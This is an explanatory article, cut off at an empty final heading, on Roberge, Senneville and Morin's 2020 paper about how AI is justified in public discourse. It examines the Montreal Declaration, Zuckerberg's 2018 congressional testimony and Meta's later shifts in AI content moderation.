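# "How to translate artificial intelligence?": Roberge, Senneville and Morin on myths and justifications in public discourse

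## The article, its authors and its method (2016–2020)

*How to translate artificial intelligence?* is an article by Jonathan Roberge, Marius Senneville and Kevin Morin about how people explain and defend artificial intelligence (AI) in public. It appeared in April 2020 in *Big Data & Society*, a journal of social research on data and algorithms. Roberge and colleagues mainly argue that AI has no ready-made public meaning. People attach hopes and fears to it, which, according to the abstract, "must find a specific language to move past a state of latency". Those who supply that language influence what the public takes AI to be, and so help to make it legitimate. The article examines three cases: the Montreal Declaration, a set of ten ethical principles for AI from December 2018; Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony to the US Congress; and the debate on autonomous weapons, which campaigners call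 "killer robots". This account is based on the article's abstract and on what other scholars quote and report from it.

Roberge is a full professor at the Institut national de la recherche scientifique (INRS) in Montreal and has held the Canada Research Chair in Digital Culture since 2012, according to the author profile on the website The Conversation. Senneville was Roberge's master's student and shared an office at the institute with Morin. *Reconfiguration des liens de collaboration entre acteurs industriels et universitaires* (2021), the thesis Senneville wrote there under the surname Senneville-Robert, cites the article on the question of which industrial, scientific, governmental and civic actors can influence the course of AI's development. That question is about power, which helps explain why three authors interested in rhetoric took their central concept from a study of power relations.

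### Translation, from scallops to AI

The title uses "translation" in the French sociologist Michel Callon's sense, meaning the work by which some actors define a problem for others and come to speak on their behalf. Callon (1986) developed the idea in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, using the case of a scallop fishery in Brittany. During the 1970s the scallop stock off Brest collapsed, and catches in nearby St Brieuc Bay were falling too. Three marine researchers had seen scallop larvae in Japan attach themselves to collectors hung in the sea, safe from predators, before growers sowed the young shellfish on the sea bed. At a conference in Brest in 1972, scientists and fishermen's representatives discussed whether France could do the same.

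Callon divides what followed into four steps, which may overlap. The first, problematisation, means defining an issue so that certain actors and solutions become indispensable. The researchers turned the decline of the fishery into a biological question, whether larvae of the local species, *Pecten maximus*, anchor themselves. In the same papers they also defined the other parties. They described the fishermen as greedy for quick profit but aware of their long-term interest, fellow scientists as knowing nothing about scallops but wishing to learn, and the scallops as a species that would multiply if sheltered. On these descriptions, every party needed an answer to the anchoring question and had to go through the three researchers' programme to get it. Callon calls this an "obligatory passage point".

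The next step is interessement, a French term for the devices that hold others in their assigned roles by weakening their ties to anyone who might define them differently. One device was a line of fine-meshed bags under water, which protected the larvae from starfish, currents and dredges. The researchers also met the fishermen's delegates to show them graphs of the shrinking stock, and published their work for colleagues.

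Enrolment follows if the others accept their roles, and here it took much bargaining. The larvae anchored best where the tidal currents were weakest. They grew slowly on straw or vegetable horsehair because these materials kept water from circulating, so the researchers adjusted the equipment. Colleagues would accept a modest number of anchored larvae as proof if the researchers credited earlier work. The fishermen's delegates agreed without discussion.

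In the last step, mobilisation, a few representatives come to stand for a silent mass. Callon writes that "to speak for others is to first silence those in whose name we speak." About a hundred larvae in the nets stood for all the scallops of the bay, a few delegates for all the fishermen, and the scientists at a conference for their whole discipline. The researchers converted larvae into numbers and numbers into curves, and in November 1974, in an amphitheatre in Brest, three people spoke for the scallops, the fishermen and the scientists.

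In later years, however, the collectors stayed empty. One Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen dredged up the young scallops that their own delegates had promised to leave alone, and the researchers' laboratory director and funders began to have doubts. Callon calls this dissidence. It matters for any later use of the theory because translation, in Callon's sense, can fail at any point, and even a spokesperson who looks secure may later be contradicted.

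Applying the scheme to AI means asking who defined the problem that AI is supposed to solve, and who fell silent when someone else began to speak for them. The most detailed description of how the article does this is in Blottiere's *Entre économie politique des controverses et visibilités controversées* (2022), another master's thesis that Roberge supervised. According to Blottiere, the article uses three terms (translation, translator and problematisation) to observe how spokespeople stabilise a picture of AI as inevitable, positive and revolutionary, above all for the economy. That summary doesn't mention interessement or mobilisation. Roberge, Senneville and Morin seem to have borrowed Callon's vocabulary selectively, keeping the parts that suit public speech and leaving aside material devices such as the nets and bags.

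### Justification and feedback

In this literature, a justification is a public argument that a technology or an institution is legitimate, usually made in response to criticism. Roberge had already used the notion in *Being the King Kong of algorithmic culture is a tough job* (Roberge and Melançon, 2017), which studied how Google defended Project Glass, a small computer worn like a pair of glasses. It sorted the company's arguments into four "regimes of justification": techno-scientific, economic, political and moral–aesthetic. Roberge and Melançon described Google's efforts as adaptive and performative (performative speech helps bring about what it describes). They also followed the debate for 18 months after the announcement and found that the mounting criticism was performative too. Critics contested what Glass stood for on several grounds at once, and Roberge and Melançon expected its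 meaning to stay ambiguous for some time.

By 2020 Roberge and colleagues had expanded their vocabulary. They write in the abstract that translations depend on their context and are "highly performative": through them, justifications become legitimate claims, the people who translate become "discursive entrepreneurs", and relations of power give rise to new kinds of governance and governmentality. A justification begins as one party's reply to a critic. It becomes a legitimate claim once journalists, officials and other companies repeat it as the normal way to talk about the subject, and it no longer sounds like a reply. "Entrepreneur" is apt because the person who first put the justification into words gains standing from its spread, perhaps a seat on a committee or a reputation as the person to call.

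Governmentality is Michel Foucault's term for the techniques and ways of thinking that steer conduct, often without direct command. Roberge, Morin and Senneville explain their use of it in a companion piece from the same year, *Deep Learning's Governmentality* (2020). They take from Foucault the ideas that power and knowledge are inseparable, that both work through mobile networks, and that authority is a matter of techniques. They also separate governmentality from "governance", the word that officials and companies prefer for their own activity and tend to use as if it always meant good governance. The authors argue that in Montreal, talk of governance made almost everyone a "partner" in collective self-management, and that power consisted mainly in keeping money and other resources circulating, and hardly at all in forbidding anything.

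The abstract ends with the adjective "cybernetic". Cybernetics is the mid-twentieth-century science of control through feedback. The standard example is a thermostat, which measures the error and corrects for it. Roberge and colleagues call an arrangement cybernetic when those who run it treat criticism as one more input, adjust, and carry on. In the chapter, they object that such an arrangement leaves no room for checks and balances or for an independent regulator. The article's passage on the Montreal Declaration is sharper: criticism "is more or less neutralized, if not recycled, by justificatory discourses" (quoted in Raso 2024, *Responsible AI*, *McGill Law Journal*).

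Critics have less influence in the passage that Raso quotes than in the study of Glass. In 2017 they could still unsettle what a product meant, whereas here they mostly supply material to the other side. The claim is plausible for a good deal of corporate ethics, but it is hard to test. If a company shows its power by ignoring critics and its ability to absorb criticism by answering them, then no behaviour could count against the thesis. The thesis needs some sign that criticism has worked, such as a binding rule or an abandoned product. Callon had such signs in the empty collectors and the Christmas Eve raid. "How to translate artificial intelligence?" mentions no equivalent in its abstract.

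### What "myth" means here

The subtitle refers to myths, but the abstract does not list them. In research on technology and culture, a myth is a widely shared story about what a technology is or will do, which gives the technology meaning and authority whether or not it is true. The communication scholar Vincent Mosco said that myths "are not true or false, but living or dead". Natale and Ballatore (2020), in *Imagining the thinking machine*, took that remark as the starting point for a history of early AI. They gathered 1,240 articles from *Scientific American* and about 600 from *New Scientist*, published between 1950 and 1975, and read roughly 100 from each magazine closely. The contributors habitually described computers in words taken from human and animal life, presented current shortcomings as problems that would soon be solved, and argued with sceptics throughout. Much of this came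 from leading AI researchers, which counts against the older view that journalists invented the idea of the thinking machine while scientists tried to restrain them.

Ballatore and Natale (2023), in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, list five beliefs that make up this myth:

- thinking can be reduced to calculation with symbols;
- the human brain is equivalent to a computer;
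- a thinking machine is feasible in the near future;
- computer scientists are heroes on the point of building it;
- computers will surpass people in every field and transform society.

Calling these beliefs a myth means that they have spread through a culture and have effects there. The analysis holds even if some of them are true or come true. Natale and Ballatore ask researchers to study all such stories in the same way, whether or not they are accurate. They take this rule from the sociologist of science David Bloor, whose principle of symmetry Callon had also extended.

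The two historians of myth also argue that doubters help to keep the myth alive, because a question without a final answer goes on drawing attention. Roberge and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but their reason is that critics give the defenders of AI something to answer. Blottiere's summary also connects myth with translation, saying that when controversies break out, key actors in AI keep their positions by reworking its earlier promises and myths. Roberge has since drawn the same link to Mosco in *(Un)stable diffusions* (McKelvey, Redden and colleagues, 2024), which he co-authored and which cites the article on the prominence of hype and place hype in the long history of the "technological sublime".

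### The Montreal fieldwork

For the companion chapter, Roberge, Senneville and Morin carried out what they call an ethnographic investigation of the Montreal AI hub between 2016 and 2018. They interviewed 12 machine learning specialists and 4 science journalists, and collected over 400 articles from local newspapers and monthlies in French and English. Montreal was a natural choice. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR had funded work on deep learning, the training of many-layered networks of artificial neurons, when few others were interested in it. By the time of the fieldwork, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, one of the method's pioneers, was a local celebrity.

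Between May 2016 and July 2017, the Montreal newspaper *La Presse* printed 161 articles focusing on developments in AI, and 126 of them (78%) named Bengio, according to a count the chapter takes from an unpublished manuscript by Mathieu Bourgault. Quebec's government set up an AI cluster with an initial budget of C$100 million, and the cluster devoted 80% of its funds to MILA, the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, which Bengio directed. The businessman Boivin, one of the two people who presided over the cluster, became head of MILA's board some months later.

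Roberge and colleagues link the talk of a revolution to the rise of a charismatic leader, and the hype to local actors' growing capacity to set up institutions quickly. The figures are striking, but they would look much the same if journalists and ministers had independently turned to the best-known local scientist. Counting names also doesn't show what the articles said about Bengio. The interviews add some less positive accounts. A computer scientist in health care compared the funding policy to "betting on a single number at the casino roulette". Another dismissed the field's "open science" as fake, because companies shared their algorithms and kept the data. At least two more, in public universities, said that they had hardly any graduate students left. Yet Roberge and colleagues report that most interviewees held largely consensual views, and only two or three were critical. The chapter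 quotes this minority at the greatest length. It also relies on researchers and journalists to describe a system in which ministers, university heads and executives made many of the decisions.

These data belong to the chapter. The same three people wrote both texts at about the same time, and both discuss the Montreal Declaration. But nothing establishes that the article draws on the interviews or the press collection, so they cannot be counted as evidence for its claims.

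### Comparing three cases

Roberge, Senneville and Morin make an interpretive comparison of three episodes in which AI "was deciphered to the public", examining both the rational arguments and the "rhetorical maneuvers". The episodes have little in common on the surface. In Montreal, a group of institutions drafted principles; in Washington, a single chief executive answered legislators' questions; and norms on autonomous weapons were renegotiated over a long period, with no central speaker. This variety is useful because a manoeuvre that appears in all three episodes is less likely to be peculiar to one city or company. Close reading can also show how the manoeuvre works, down to the choice of words.

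Three cases chosen for their interest cannot show how common the manoeuvre is. Roberge, Senneville and Morin do not explain in the abstract why they picked these three, and they present each as an occasion on which somebody managed, or was managing, to make AI acceptable. A comparison with a failed attempt would have been more informative, as the fishermen's revolt was for Callon. One also cannot tell from speeches and declarations alone whether an audience believed them. This matters most for the word "performative", because showing that a way of speaking helped bring about what it described requires evidence from outside the speech, such as a statute that adopts its terms or a regulator who cites it as a reason to wait. Where no law followed, the translation may have worked, or the legislature may have been slow or divided.

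The article also partly conflicts with its model. Callon asked observers to be agnostic, describing all parties in the same terms and not judging how those parties saw society. In their abstract, Roberge and colleagues do judge the stakeholders behind the Montreal Declaration, writing that they set the terms of the debate "while avoiding substantive commitment". In the chapter they ask for "agnostic and critical reflexivity", and explain that a critic of the black box should find out how people built it rather than set fire to it. Whether they keep that balance depends on how they treat particular cases, and the Declaration is the one they knew best.

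## The Montreal Declaration as the authors read it (2017–2018)

The Montreal Declaration began at a forum on socially responsible AI, which the Université de Montréal and Quebec's research funding agency, the Fonds de recherche du Québec, held on 2 and 3 November 2017. At its close, a committee of nine presented a preliminary text based on seven values: autonomy, justice, well-being, privacy, democracy, knowledge and responsibility. The committee included Yoshua Bengio, the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac, who led the project, and Joëlle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University. In their interim report of June 2018, Déclaration de Montréal (2018), the organisers explain that they kept the text deliberately simple and consensual so that the public could interpret and complete it.

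Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* reports that the consultation that followed had 15 workshops over three months, with more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders. Dilhac later told Parliament there were over 20 events in eight months, a count that includes meetings in Paris and Brussels (testimony on openparliament.ca). Raso writes of two years of consultations, but only 13 months passed between the forum and the launch. The Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* lists eight "citizen cafés" in public libraries in spring 2018, along with sessions in an undergraduate course and larger workshops at an arts centre in Montreal and a museum in Quebec City.

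Each session opened with an introduction to AI and its ethical issues. Groups of five to eight people then discussed a short scenario set in 2025 with a facilitator. In one scenario, a couple owned a kitchen appliance that planned their meals, and data on their sleep and fat consumption went to their health insurer. Participants first named the ethical problems and then worked back to what Quebec should do between 2018 and 2020. One group that discussed the appliance proposed an overhaul of the Consumer Protection Act.

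That proposal was typical. According to the Déclaration de Montréal interim report, every table wanted legal provisions, training for everyone, and independent bodies to oversee AI. The great majority of participants wanted to prevent monopolies, and some wanted to limit companies' influence by coercive means. Participants also raised matters that the seven values did not cover well, including the environment, and the organisers listed several possible new principles.

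The university presented the final version on 4 December 2018. Its press release, *Developing AI in a responsible way* (2018), lists ten principles: well-being, autonomy, privacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, diversity, prudence, responsibility and sustainable development. The full text of the Montréal Declaration (2018) spells these out in 62 numbered sub-principles.

### Who defined the problem

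Roberge and colleagues treat the Declaration as a case of translation in Callon's sense. As Raso reports their argument, the drafters defined in advance the issues they offered to resolve, which left each of the other parties a limited role in governing AI. Because the text barely acknowledges how serious the risks are, Roberge and colleagues regard this as a form of techno-solutionism, the habit of treating social questions as problems that technology can fix.

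The organisers' account of their method supports much of this. They write in the Déclaration de Montréal interim report that the forum text had settled the "what", meaning which principles a declaration should contain. The workshops were to anticipate how controversies might arise and what could be done about them. The introductory talks ended on the general question of how society should be organised to make ethical use of intelligent machines. The question presupposed that society would use them. The organisers also described the seven values as a basic moral vocabulary for starting the discussion, which is very close to Roberge and colleagues' point that hopes and fears about AI need a language.

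In the Montreal Declaration's workshops, citizens shared their experience and proposed solutions. Ethicists were to clarify the issues and tell participants which of their arguments were mistaken or biased, and why. Expert committees then developed the proposals and wrote the recommendations, promising to stay faithful to the workshops' results. The role of governments and companies was mainly to receive the recommendations. Experts therefore framed the discussion and settled its final form, although the organisers insisted that no expert should reason in the citizens' place.

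However, the citizens did more than approve the draft. The new principles that the organisers drew from the workshops in June included prudence, diversity, equity and a principle on the environment, and all four are in the December text. The experts might have added them anyway, since other ethical codes of the time covered similar ground, but the sequence is hard to reconcile with the idea that the preliminary text fixed the outcome.

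The consultation also asked, to some extent, whether a technology should exist. Raso, borrowing the article's words (from page 6), charges that the Declaration avoids asking whether AI technologies are "safe, should be developed, or whether certain surveillance technologies should be made illegal." But in the workshops the organisers presented the case of Melody, a medical chatbot. The interim report uses it to ask whether such a program should replace doctors at all, and notes that one might prefer to spend the money on training more of them. Little of this survived into the final text. The Montréal Declaration reserves the decision to kill for human beings and rules out "oppressive surveillance" as a means of imposing a lifestyle on people, but it names no surveillance technology that a government should ban and leaves others to decide which surveillance is oppressive.

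### Dangers and critics

Two of the passages that Raso quotes come from page 4 of the article, and one concerns dangers. According to Roberge and colleagues, when the Declaration mentions dangers, it is to "signify a vague sense of awareness". Its preamble states that intelligent machines can restrict people's choices, lower living standards, disrupt the job market, influence politics, clash with fundamental rights and worsen inequality, but it gives no example, cause or responsible party for any of these. The next paragraph begins by stating that the lower the risks of deployment, the greater the benefits will be. The Declaration therefore treats risk as something to reduce on the way to deployment, and its drafters hope that the principles will help to cultivate "social trust" in AI systems. The article's reading fits the text well on this point.

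The other passage is about criticism, which justificatory discourse has "neutralized, if not recycled". The introduction to the Déclaration de Montréal interim report illustrates this best. The organisers list objections that people had put to them as questions: whether this was a rather futile exercise for academics, whether a set of ethical principles for AI would end up endorsing AI, and why they did not spend the effort on criticising it. They reply that none of these is a bad question and that distrust of innovators has a historical basis. Then they ask the critics not to undermine efforts to steer society's future, and to support the deliberation by taking part in it. They add that criticism alone will neither stop nor divert technological innovation.

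This courteous answer turns an objection to the exercise into a reason for joining it. The interim report contains a diagram of the process as a loop, in which deliberation leads to recommendations, recommendations to social experience, and experience to new questions. The final text is also open to revision based on "user feedback". Roberge and colleagues call such arrangements cybernetic, which is an almost literal description.

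Still, organisers should normally publish objections and reply to them, so the test should be whether any objection changed the result. Worries about the environment and discrimination did make it into the principles. The objection that ethical principles amount to an endorsement changed nothing, and it is hard to see how it could have without ending the project. The article's claim seems right about criticism of the exercise itself but too sweeping about criticism of AI's effects.

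### Two clauses compared

In the remaining quotation, from page 6, Roberge, Senneville and Morin write that the sub-principles "do not even specifically address AI". Taken literally, this is wrong, since all but five of the 62 mention AI or algorithms. It makes more sense as a complaint that their content is not specific to AI. The first sub-principle, for example, requires AI systems to help people improve their living conditions, health and working conditions, which one could also ask of a hospital or a bus company.

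Under sub-principle 6.2, the development of AI systems "must help eliminate relationships of domination" that arise because some people or groups have more power, money or knowledge than others. In their companion chapter, Roberge and colleagues use this as their example of a principle that is overly naive or contradicts the economic reality of deep learning.

Suppose a delivery company buys software to assign routes and rate its drivers. The managers already have more power and money than the drivers, and the software gives them more information too. Sub-principle 6.1 would require the designers to avoid discrimination, such as against drivers of a particular ethnic group. Under 6.2, the software would have to reduce the inequality between managers and drivers. Perhaps the drivers could see all the data about themselves, contest a rating, or have a say in whether the company used the software.

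But the clause puts this duty on "AIS development" (AIS stands for AI systems) without naming who is responsible. The software firm cannot rewrite the drivers' contracts, and the delivery company has little reason to. A union could quote the clause in a dispute but could not enforce it. The Declaration provides for no complaints body and no penalty. A court could act only if a legislature made the clause law, and legislators would then have to define domination, since nearly every employer has more power than its employees. The clause is also awkward for some of the people who helped write it. Pineau, whom the Declaration credits as one of its 18 writers, was by then director of Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal, and Facebook's advantage over its users consists largely of knowledge.

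Sub-principle 5.5, by comparison, requires public authorities to make the code of their decision-making algorithms accessible to everyone, except where misuse would carry a high risk of serious danger. If a city ranks applicants for social housing by algorithm, it is clear who must release what, and to whom. A single request for the code would show whether the city complied. Sub-principles 5.3 and 8.3 are almost as definite. The first also gives the relevant public authorities access to private code, and the second requires tests before a system goes on the market and opens those tests to the authorities.

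Companies that sell software to governments would probably resist these demands, citing trade secrecy. Sub-principle 5.5 also doesn't specify who decides that an algorithm is dangerous, and a machine-learning system's code doesn't reveal much without the trained model or the data. Even so, a legislator could put 5.5 into a statute almost unchanged, which nobody could do with 6.2.

This comparison bears on the central phrase of the abstract, where Roberge and colleagues write that stakeholders set the terms of the debate "while avoiding substantive commitment". The phrase could mean that the Declaration has no definite content, which is true of many clauses but false of some important ones. It could also mean that signing creates no obligation, which is true of every clause, so clause 5.5 is as unenforceable as 6.2.

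The Declaration's defenders agree that it is not binding and think it should work that way. In testimony to Parliament, available on openparliament.ca, Dilhac said that the text was meant to guide standards, legislation and regulation, and compared it to the Helsinki Declaration, a non-binding text on bioethics. Dilhac also said that industry must stop wanting to write the ethical principles in place of citizens and experts, and the laws in place of parliaments. This is in tension with Pineau's role as one of the Declaration's writers. Catherine Régis, a law professor who helped write the Declaration, defends its generality in Innovating Canada's *How Ethical Frameworks Can Unleash the Full Power of AI*, an undated sponsored article. Régis says that general principles can accompany an organisation's thinking "rather than constrain them with rigid requirements", but also that the framework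 must evolve alongside binding norms and sanctions.

In the companion chapter, Roberge and colleagues are less charitable. They call the self-regulation behind such initiatives a "loose, sickly effort to not legislate" and, borrowing a phrase from the scholar Wagner, describe the Declaration as "an escape from regulation". This seems an unfair description of what the drafters wanted, because Dilhac, Régis and Bengio all publicly called for legislation. But a voluntary text can delay legislation whatever its writers intend, if a government can cite it as proof that action is already being taken.

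### Consultation and legitimacy

In the fifth chapter of a 2021 thesis, Senneville compares the public consultations for the Declaration and for Quayside, a plan to redevelop disused port land in Toronto. Senneville argues that both enrolled the public to capture democratic legitimacy. In Montreal, Bengio's scientific reputation got the project going. The workshops then added the authority of "the citizens", for whom some 500 participants served as spokespeople. Researchers known for their work on algorithms could afterwards use this combined authority, which Senneville calls a "weapon of mass legitimation", in debates where they had no special expertise and in negotiations over new institutions that mix university and industry.

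The most critical testimony comes from one of the thesis's 12 interviewees, a professor of AI outside the main Montreal laboratories who had attended a workshop. The professor called it demagogic validation, because everyone will say no when asked whether robots should kill. The professor found the discussion materials close to science fiction and, after asking why the group was discussing events 50 years away, was told that people had to think about distant risks to act correctly now. The professor would have preferred to discuss companies that trade in personal data.

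That account describes a single session, and the published materials only partly support it. The scenarios were set in 2025, seven years ahead. The one about the kitchen appliance dealt with the transfer of personal data to an insurer, which is nearly the subject the professor missed. Participants also asked for legislation, although the document they were helping to write was voluntary.

According to the same professor, some companies refused to sign because their lawyers thought the text offered no basis on which a company could commit itself. This is closer to the article's view than the other possible reading, that companies refused because the text had some force. Innovating Canada nevertheless reports more than 2,200 individual and 200 organisational signatories.

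Bengio defended the Declaration in an article for The Conversation in December 2018, writing that it rested on "vast consensus" and that people with all forms of expertise, including sociologists, helped make it. The workshops reached well beyond the university, but people who sign up for an evening on AI ethics are not a representative sample of the population, and people easily agree on principles this general. According to the Montréal Declaration, none of its 18 credited writers held a post in sociology. Bengio makes better points elsewhere in the article, writing that governments will have to force businesses to use methods that reduce discrimination, and that questions about the abuse of technology are ultimately political.

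The organisers were open about wanting legitimacy. The drafters claim stronger legitimacy for the proposals as one of three advantages of their method, and Dilhac told Parliament that only a participatory process could sustain the trust that the deployment of AI requires. In the thesis, Senneville-Robert asks who gets to use this legitimacy. The thesis cites researchers at IRIS, a Quebec research institute, who argued that Montreal's ethical "seal" would give investors and entrepreneurs a competitive advantage without guaranteeing any benefit to the citizens who had paid for the industry. The most prudent hypothesis, according to the thesis, is that the drafters sincerely wanted responsible AI and also raised the international profile of the local industry.

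Senneville goes too far in writing that the Declaration totally ignores political economy. Sub-principle 6.5 calls for recognizing users' digital activity as labour that creates value, and 7.6 calls for enough variety of AI services to prevent de facto monopolies. But no clause deals with the return that taxpayers should get on public investment in AI, which is the thesis's more specific complaint.

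Events went differently in Toronto. Sidewalk Labs, a company belonging to Google's parent Alphabet, announced the Quayside project in October 2017 with a public agency, Waterfront Toronto. It promised a year of consultation and a budget of US$50 million, and later reported that it had consulted more than 21,000 residents, some 40 times as many people as were consulted in Montreal. Senneville-Robert nevertheless describes a substantial campaign of opposition to the plans for residents' data and to the privatisation of government functions. The outcomes may have differed because people in Toronto could reject a particular company's plan for a particular place, whereas critics in Montreal faced a list of aims that most of them shared.

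### The state and the Observatory

The Quebec government was enrolled early. In May 2018, before the Declaration was finished, the committee steering the province's AI cluster delivered a strategy to the economy ministry. It recommended building expertise in responsible AI, partly because this could make the region more competitive, and proposed an observatory. The International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technologies followed, with funding of more than C$2 million a year for at least five years, according to Senneville-Robert. Lyse Langlois, another of the Declaration's writers, headed it. Quebec's chief scientist, Rémi Quirion, said in *Developing AI in a responsible way* that the Observatory, announced the day before the Declaration's launch, would "most certainly be based on the principles contained in the Declaration". The clearest evidence that the translation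 succeeded, at least with the state, is that within 13 months a text by a small group of academics had become the reference point for a publicly funded institution.

Roberge and colleagues complain in the companion chapter that the Observatory had more members from computer science than from sociology and communication studies combined. They take this as a sign that its founders poorly understood what social science contributes to the study of social impacts. Senneville, who co-wrote that chapter, gives figures in the thesis that suggest a different balance, with at least 82 researchers in the social sciences, 54 in science and technology, and 21 in health. By this count, social scientists made up just over half of the membership.

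Both statements could be accurate. "Social sciences" may well include law, management and industrial relations, so sociology and communication studies could account for only a small part of the 82. The "science and technology" group may include engineers who are not computer scientists. The complaint cannot be confirmed or refuted without a breakdown by discipline, but a body made up mostly of social scientists is weak evidence that its founders had little use for social science.

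## Zuckerberg before Congress and the debate on killer robots (2018 onward)

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, testified before Congress in spring 2018. Roberge and colleagues write in their abstract that he presented machine learning as the answer to "the many problems the platform might encounter". They give no examples there, but readers can check the claim against the transcripts of the hearings.

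In 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, created a personality quiz app that about 300,000 people installed. Facebook then let apps collect data about users' friends too, so Kogan obtained information on up to 87 million people. Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, bought the data. Facebook learned of this from journalists in 2015. It accepted the firm's word that the data no longer existed, and told neither the users nor the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In March 2018 new press reports suggested that the firm had lied. Two Senate committees then called Zuckerberg to testify on 10 April, and a House committee called him for the next day.

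Zuckerberg's answer to this scandal had little to do with AI. His prepared statement appears in the official transcript of the first hearing, the U.S. Senate's *Facebook, Social Media Privacy, and the Use and Abuse of Data* (2019). In the section on Cambridge Analytica, he promises audits of suspicious apps, tighter limits on what developers can see, and simpler privacy controls. He first mentions AI when discussing Russian interference in elections, as a means of removing fake accounts. The abstract's "many problems" is therefore too broad, since at least in this statement, Zuckerberg proposes AI for abuse of the platform but not for the misuse of data.

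### What AI was supposed to fix

Zuckerberg claimed that AI was already succeeding against terrorist content. He told Senator John Thune that 99% of the ISIS and al-Qaida material Facebook took down was flagged by AI systems before any human saw it. He told Senator Dianne Feinstein that new AI tools had helped remove tens of thousands of fake accounts around elections in France, Germany and Alabama. He called hate speech one of the hardest problems because it requires recognising slurs in many languages. He was optimistic that AI would handle some of these nuances within five to ten years, or between 2023 and 2028.

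Journalists soon misreported the 99%. Scientific American's *Can AI Really Solve Facebook's Problems?* described it as the share of all ISIS and al-Qaida propaganda that Facebook's algorithms find and delete, and CBS News made much the same mistake. The figure is actually the share of removed propaganda that Facebook's software flagged. Suppose ISIS supporters posted 1,000 videos and Facebook took down 500, of which its software had flagged 495. The company could truthfully report 99% with half the videos still online. The Counter Extremism Project's *CEP On Facebook Senate Hearing*, a statement from a group that monitors extremists, calls Zuckerberg's claims false. The group said it still regularly found extremist content on the site. That could be true even if the 99% is accurate, and it bears more directly on what users see.

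An exchange at the House hearing shows how a criticism can become a reason for automation. Representative David McKinley of West Virginia accused Facebook of enabling illegal opioid sales. According to UPI (2018), Zuckerberg called this a terrible issue, said that even 20,000 reviewers could not look at all of the tens of billions of daily posts, and concluded, "What we need to do is build more AI tools". CBS News noted that he gave no timeline.

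Each step in that answer is reasonable, but Zuckerberg treats the platform's size, which a critic might consider part of the problem, as a fixed condition that rules out human review as a full solution. That leaves software that Facebook would build and run itself. He reasoned the same way about hate speech when he told Thune that "until we get it more automated, there is a higher error rate" than he was happy with. On this view, mistakes in moderation show that Facebook needs more AI. In Callon's vocabulary, one could call this a problematisation, with Facebook's engineers as the obligatory passage point. This only illustrates the framework, since Roberge and colleagues do not analyse individual answers in their abstract.

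Zuckerberg did not offer AI as the solution in every answer. Senator Patrick Leahy described a post calling for the death of a Muslim journalist in Myanmar, which had passed through Facebook's detection system and stayed up until civil society groups had complained repeatedly. Zuckerberg replied, without proposing any new AI, that Facebook would hire dozens more Burmese-speaking reviewers, work with local groups to identify hate figures, and set up a team to change the product there. Facebook was also expanding its security and content review staff from about 15,000 to more than 20,000 that year, and Fortune (2018) reports that 200 people worked on counterterrorism alongside the AI tools.

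Zuckerberg used AI both to discourage regulation and to raise the possibility of new duties for platforms. He told Senator Orrin Hatch that rules on sensitive uses such as face recognition must leave American companies room to innovate, or they would fall behind Chinese competitors. But when Senator John Cornyn asked whether platforms were responsible for their content, Zuckerberg agreed that they were. He added that existing rules dated from a time when companies could only react to complaints, and that society would have to decide when to require them to act before anyone complained. This argument was risky for Facebook, because a company that promises software able to find illegal posts gives legislators a reason to require it to find them.

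### Meta's moderation after the hearings

Facebook moved faster than Zuckerberg had predicted, according to its own reports. Its software flagged 38% of the hate speech the company removed in early 2018 and about 97% by the end of 2020. Like the 99% figure, these percentages leave out the content that Facebook didn't remove. In internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen made public in 2021, Facebook staff estimated that the company acted on perhaps 3 to 5% of the hate speech on the site.

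Automated detection did work well for some content. Terrorist groups often post the same videos many times, so software can match new uploads against known copies, and a logo or song helps it recognise new material. Few people have an innocent reason to share such material, although journalists and researchers sometimes do. Hate speech is harder to detect because the same word may be an insult, a quotation or a joke between friends. Automation also spares moderators from viewing the worst material all day, work that has traumatised many of them. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, points out that both human and AI moderation have serious problems, and traces them to Meta's decisions to grow so large.

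In January 2025 Facebook's parent company, Meta, partly reversed course. Zuckerberg announced an end to third-party fact-checking in the United States and looser rules on hateful conduct. The company said that scanning for every kind of violation had led to too many mistakes. It would focus its automated systems on serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud, and wait for a user's report before acting on milder ones. For much of what people call hate speech, this meant returning to the reactive method that Zuckerberg had described to Thune as the company's past. Meta was now citing error, which had been an argument for automation in 2018, as a reason to automate less, although the change also reflected a different view of what it ought to remove.

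The retreat was short. In March 2026 Meta announced "more advanced AI systems" for moderation. In May it said it would cut 8,000 jobs, including some in the teams that deal with abuse of its platforms, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an essay from a civil society network. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June. The headline is misleading, because the 90% refers to work, not staff. Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload for specific formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). The change could save billions of dollars a year, according to *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员* (2026), a summary of the Financial Times report by the Chinese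 news site 凤凰网科技.

In November 2026 Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the result was "a mess". They said the systems had trouble with nuance, particularly outside English, and often took down legitimate posts, as Dupré (2026) recounts in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

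Both accounts may be right. A system can improve on average by handling English-language fraud better while handling political insults in Burmese worse, and Meta's statement has no breakdown by language. If its figures are accurate, Zuckerberg's forecast for hate speech has roughly come true within the period he gave. But the employees' main complaint is about the difficulty he named in 2018, nuance in many languages. They also said that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision corrected. This matters for the article's "cybernetic" thesis because a system that relies on feedback needs a working channel for complaints. If appeals no longer reach anyone who can act on them, the company is ignoring criticism rather than absorbing it.

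### What states negotiated in Geneva

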